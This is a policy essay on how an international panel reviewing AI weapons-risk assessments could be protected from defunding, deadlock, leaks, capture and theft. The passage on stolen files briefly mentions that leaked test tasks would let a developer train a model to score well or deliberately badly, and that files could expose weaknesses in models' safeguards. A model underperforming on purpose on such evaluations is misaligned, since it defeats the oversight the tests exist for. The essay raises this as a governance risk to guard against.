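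The best evidence for an alarming finding would be a record of a model giving someone working instructions for a weapon. The panel could not publish that record without publishing the instructions. It could describe the result in general terms, but readers would have to trust the description.

Governments also keep much less dangerous information secret. In September 2026 the Protect Democracy Project, an American non-profit, sued for documents about the White House's framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government refused in a letter dated 30 October, and the refusal became public in early November. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release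 Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. Its grounds included national security and commercial confidentiality. The Information noted that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Most of the records were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early, and the government said it had taken those names from confidential customer lists. The general rules of a testing programme seem unlikely to help someone build a weapon, but outsiders cannot judge that without reading them.

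The public knows about the framework mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities that bring other models within its scope. It is also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In June, officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. An international panel reviewing an American assessment might therefore not know what rules the testers had followed.

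The panel would also struggle to find experts without ties to the industry, as the UN AI Panel has. Some of these ties come from the research. Hong and colleagues tested models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and outside researchers usually need a developer's help to get such models. A researcher who needs a company's cooperation for the next study has a reason not to offend it. Critics could easily use this to accuse the researcher of bias, even though it does not make the research wrong.

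### An invented panel loses its largest donor

This example uses an invented panel and illustrative numbers. Thirty governments set it up to review national assessments. It has twelve reviewers and a budget of $12 million a year. Fixed costs, such as core staff and secure offices, take $6 million. The other $6 million pays for ten reviews at $600,000 each. One government provides 40% of the budget through voluntary contributions.

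After an unwelcome finding, that government stops paying. The panel loses $4.8 million and has $7.2 million left. After $6 million in fixed costs, it has $1.2 million for reviews, 80% less than before, so it can carry out two a year instead of ten.

If a donor leaves, the money for reviews falls by the donor's share of the budget divided by the share that is not fixed, which here is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. A donor that provided half the budget could stop every review by leaving. It could do this without mentioning any finding, and could describe the decision as a saving.

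The panel could limit the damage by capping each member's share of its funding. If the cap were 22%, the largest share any country pays of the UN's regular budget, losing the biggest contributor would cut reviews by 44%. The panel could also build a reserve. It would need $4.8 million to replace the original donor's money for a year, which it could save in eight years by giving up one review a year.

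### One objection in thirty

Suppose the panel can adopt a report only by consensus, and each of the 30 governments independently has a 2% chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so nearly half of all reports would fail even though each government was almost certain to agree. If the panel also needed consensus on its budget and its list of reviewers, the chance of getting all three decisions would be about 16% under the same assumptions.

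Allied governments often object to the same things, which makes accidental deadlock less likely than if every government decided independently. If the 30 governments formed 15 pairs whose members always agreed, a report would pass about 74% of the time. But the calculation understates the danger from a government determined to stop a report, because that government would object every time.

If the panel could adopt reports by a two-thirds majority and all 30 governments voted, a hostile government would need ten others to vote with it to block a report. It might succeed, as Saudi Arabia reportedly did when it won over voters to end the Yemen investigation. But it would have to persuade all ten, and other governments could see which ones had joined it.

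### A leaked dissent

Suppose that one of the 30 governments has tested a model and announced that it gives no meaningful help to people seeking biological weapons. Eleven of the panel's twelve reviewers conclude that the test was too weak to support this claim. The twelfth, a statistician, thinks it was strong enough and writes a six-page memo explaining why. The panel publishes a short summary of its finding that omits the disagreement, and a month later the memo leaks.

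The government can now say that the panel's own expert supports it and, correctly, that the panel hid this. The panel's best answer is in the scoring sheets, which show how far each participant got towards making a dangerous virus, but it cannot publish them. The public can therefore read a detailed argument against the panel, which can offer only an assurance in reply. The statistician may even be right, but outsiders have no way to find out.

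The panel would be in a much better position if it had published the eleven-to-one split in its original report, with a version of the dissent that left out dangerous details. If the dissent itself depended on secret evidence, the panel could at least explain what the disagreement was about, such as the number of participants or how the testers scored partial success. Officials would still quote the dissent, but they could no longer accuse the panel of concealing it.

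Publishing the dissent would not show which side was right, so the panel would also need to let outside statisticians with security clearance repeat the analysis. They could score the participants' work again without knowing who had used AI, then publish whether they reached the same result. The OPCW's Douma investigation did not give critics enough detail to check its engineering studies, and the argument about them lasted for years.

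### Capture by a rival state or a company

A state might want the panel to exaggerate the danger of another country's models or play down the danger of its own, or it might just want to learn secrets. A company would usually want a reassuring finding about its own models, but an alarming one about a competitor's could be just as valuable.

Appointments would be the most visible way to influence the panel. One reviewer out of twelve cannot dictate a report but can slow it down, weaken its wording or leak drafts. An independent committee could choose the reviewers, and the panel could bar them from reviewing their own government's assessments or any model in which they have a financial interest. The panel would lose some expertise under this rule, as the UN AI Panel would have under a similar one.

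Staff attract less attention than the reviewers but may have more influence, because they choose which documents the reviewers see and write many of the drafts. A government or company could offer to lend staff to the panel for free. The invented panel would find such an offer hard to refuse after losing 40% of its income, so defunding can also make capture easier. After the spying scandal in Iraq, the UN replaced inspectors on loan from governments with its own employees. A panel that did the same would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

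A company could also mislead the panel through the data it supplies. It might provide a version of the model with stronger safeguards than customers get, or share the records of three trials and withhold a fourth. Even honest reviewers could then reach the wrong conclusion. The WHO's experts in Wuhan faced a similar problem when they could not properly check summaries of patients' records. To make missing trials easier to spot, the panel could ask testers to register every trial before it starts. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance, and registered their statistical plan before they learned which participants had used AI. The panel could then repeat a random selection of tests itself.

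A rival state could gain from stealing the panel's files, even without influencing any finding. The files would contain unpublished test tasks, weaknesses in models' safeguards and perhaps records of successful attempts to get dangerous help from models. A thief could use the weaknesses and records directly. If the test tasks leaked, a developer could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them.

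The panel could reduce this risk by leaving the most sensitive files in the country that produced them and sending reviewers to read them in a secure room. It would keep only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. But the host government could watch what the reviewers read and refuse to let them back in.

### Which protection fits which attack

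Earlier panels offer a precedent for each of the main protections:

| Attack | Protection | Precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the mandate expire | A mandate that continues until members vote to end it | The UN sanctions on North Korea, which outlasted the panel that monitored them | Members may find it hard to close a bad panel |
| Stopping payments | Assessed contributions and a reserve | The UN's regular budget, which funded the Syria evidence mechanism despite Russia's opposition | Members may still pay late, and a reserve takes money from reviews |
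| Blocking consensus | Adoption by majority vote | The OPCW's 2018 decision to identify perpetrators in Syria | Outvoted governments may disown the result |
| Leaking a disagreement | Published dissents | The Chinese expert's footnotes to a 2021 report on North Korea | Opponents get an official text to quote |
| Claiming that the evidence is wrong | Preserved test records for independent re-analysis | The British inquiry that rebuilt the temperature record | The records are expensive to store and attractive to thieves |
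| Alleging bias, or causing it | Disclosure of interests | The European Medicines Agency's public database | Some experts may refuse to serve |
| Exploiting a mistake | A procedure for correcting errors | The procedure the IPCC adopted after the glacier mistake | Opponents can flood the panel with complaints |

If the panel's mandate continued by default, a hostile government could not close it alone by blocking a renewal. That government would have to win a majority vote to close the panel. The members could still hold the panel accountable by reviewing it every five years and voting to end it if its work was poor.

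Test records would be the hardest protection to set up, because repeating a test takes more than ordinary paperwork. Analysts would need the exact version of the model, the instructions testers gave it, its full answers, the participants' work and the scoring rules. Developers would have to agree to keep old versions they might otherwise delete. Li and colleagues published the software and data from their study of test recognition for anyone to use. A panel could not publish weapons tasks, so it would have to choose its outside analysts carefully, preferably from several countries and not all from governments that supported the finding.

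Disclosing members' interests would give critics material, and alleged conflicts of interest did real damage in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues. But their participants did not read that the scientist had declared the conflict, so the experiments cannot show whether disclosure helps. A disclosed tie probably does less damage than one a journalist discovers later, because the panel cannot be accused of hiding it.

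A good correction procedure would separate mistakes from findings that are out of date. If a panel correctly says that one model gives little uplift, the release of a stronger model does not make that finding wrong. Each report should therefore name the version tested, the date, and when the panel will review the finding. Anyone could submit a complaint, but the panel would have to reply only to complaints that identified a specific error. Someone who had not worked on the report should decide whether to correct it, and the panel should publish the decision and keep the old wording visible.

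### What research on dying organisations can tell designers

*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) finds that 216 of the 561 international organisations that governments created between 1815 and 2006 no longer exist. The risk is highest in the first three decades and for organisations with few members. Security organisations have been more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. A new AI weapons-risk review panel would be in those high-risk early decades. It is unclear whether it would resemble a security organisation or a technical one, because it would do technical work on a security question.

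A large staff seems to help an organisation survive. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, examined 150 organisations and found that the size of the secretariat was the only factor that clearly explained which ones died without a replacement. Their estimates imply that an organisation with more than 50 staff ran between a tenth and a quarter of a smaller one's risk of dying this way. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large staff can actively resist outside pressure.

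The invented panel could hardly afford this. Fifty people would cost $7.5 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each, more than its entire fixed budget. If the panel hired them without raising more money and then lost the donor who provides 40% of its funding, it would have $7.2 million left, too little to pay them. A small panel might do better to share staff and offices with an established organisation, although it would then also share that organisation's financial troubles.

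The same study gives less support to other protections. Clauses that make a treaty easier to change had no clear effect on survival. In the detailed results, organisations that could decide by majority seem to have been more likely to die in roughly their first dozen years and less likely afterwards. That estimate is imprecise, but it is a reason not to assume that majority voting would help a new panel survive. The main benefit of majority voting is that the panel could keep producing reports.

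Withdrawals by member governments do not generally make international organisations more likely to die, according to *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), which studied 532 organisations. The departure of a founding member increased the risk. The departure of an economically powerful member was associated with a better chance of survival, perhaps because the remaining members reformed the organisation or the powerful state later came back. If the United States helped to found the panel and then left, it would be both a founder and economically powerful, so these findings do not clearly predict whether the panel would survive.

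An organisation's work can continue after it closes. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra (2023) examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that 21 had passed legal arrangements or assets on to successors. The panel could prepare for closure by naming in its founding document who would receive its test records, so that another group could continue unfinished reviews.

All this research has serious weaknesses as a guide to protecting expert panels. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts only organisations with a written charter, at least three member states and their own administration. A panel set up by a UN resolution would not normally qualify, so the studies provide little evidence about bodies such as the North Korea panel.

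The finding about staff is also less certain than it looks. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of their 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They counted an organisation without exact numbers as small if other records gave no sign of a large staff. Failed organisations may have left fewer records, which could make small organisations look more likely to fail than they were. Debre and Dijkstra also acknowledge that powerful states may invest in organisations they already want to keep. That support would then explain both the large staff and the organisation's survival.

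Most importantly, these studies measure whether a panel survives, not whether it stays independent. They would count a panel that lasted a century as a success even if it had never criticised anyone.

### Would governments cooperate with a panel they could not control?

A panel with secure funding, a permanent mandate and no government veto might be free to publish but still have no assessments to review. Tony Oweke warned in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers. A weapons-risk panel would have a bigger problem than one that reviews published research, because it would depend on governments for the assessments. The US administration has refused to make the rules of its testing framework public, so it is unlikely to share the results with an international panel.

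The best response is to let governments influence some parts of the work but not the conclusions. They could help choose which questions the panel examines, correct factual errors in drafts and ask it to remove dangerous details. Each step should have a deadline, so that a government could not stall a report by failing to reply. If removing a detail weakened the public case for a finding, the panel could say so in the report.

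The *International AI Safety Report* already works similarly. Bengio and colleagues explain that advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. This arrangement kept many governments involved, though it did not persuade the United States to back the second edition. The report also faced an easier test than a weapons-risk panel would, because its writers did not need anyone's secrets.

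Each government would like to know whether its rivals' assessments are sound, so the panel could encourage governments to take part by sharing its confidential reviews only with those that submitted assessments of their own. This would also give a hostile state a reason to join and steal what it could, so the panel would have to limit the shared reviews to what a government needed to judge the conclusion.

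Secrecy can also hurt governments. After the White House decided not to publish its framework, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about them. A government that wants companies and allies to trust its testing may therefore accept some outside checks.

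If a government refused to cooperate, the panel could publish a finding that it had too little evidence to judge that government's claims. The finding would not show whether the model was dangerous, and a powerful government might not mind it, but it would stop the government from presenting an unchecked assessment as one the panel had approved. The panel could begin with willing governments and with the assessments that developers publish. This would give it a record of reviews that others could examine, although the record might omit the models the panel most needed to understand.
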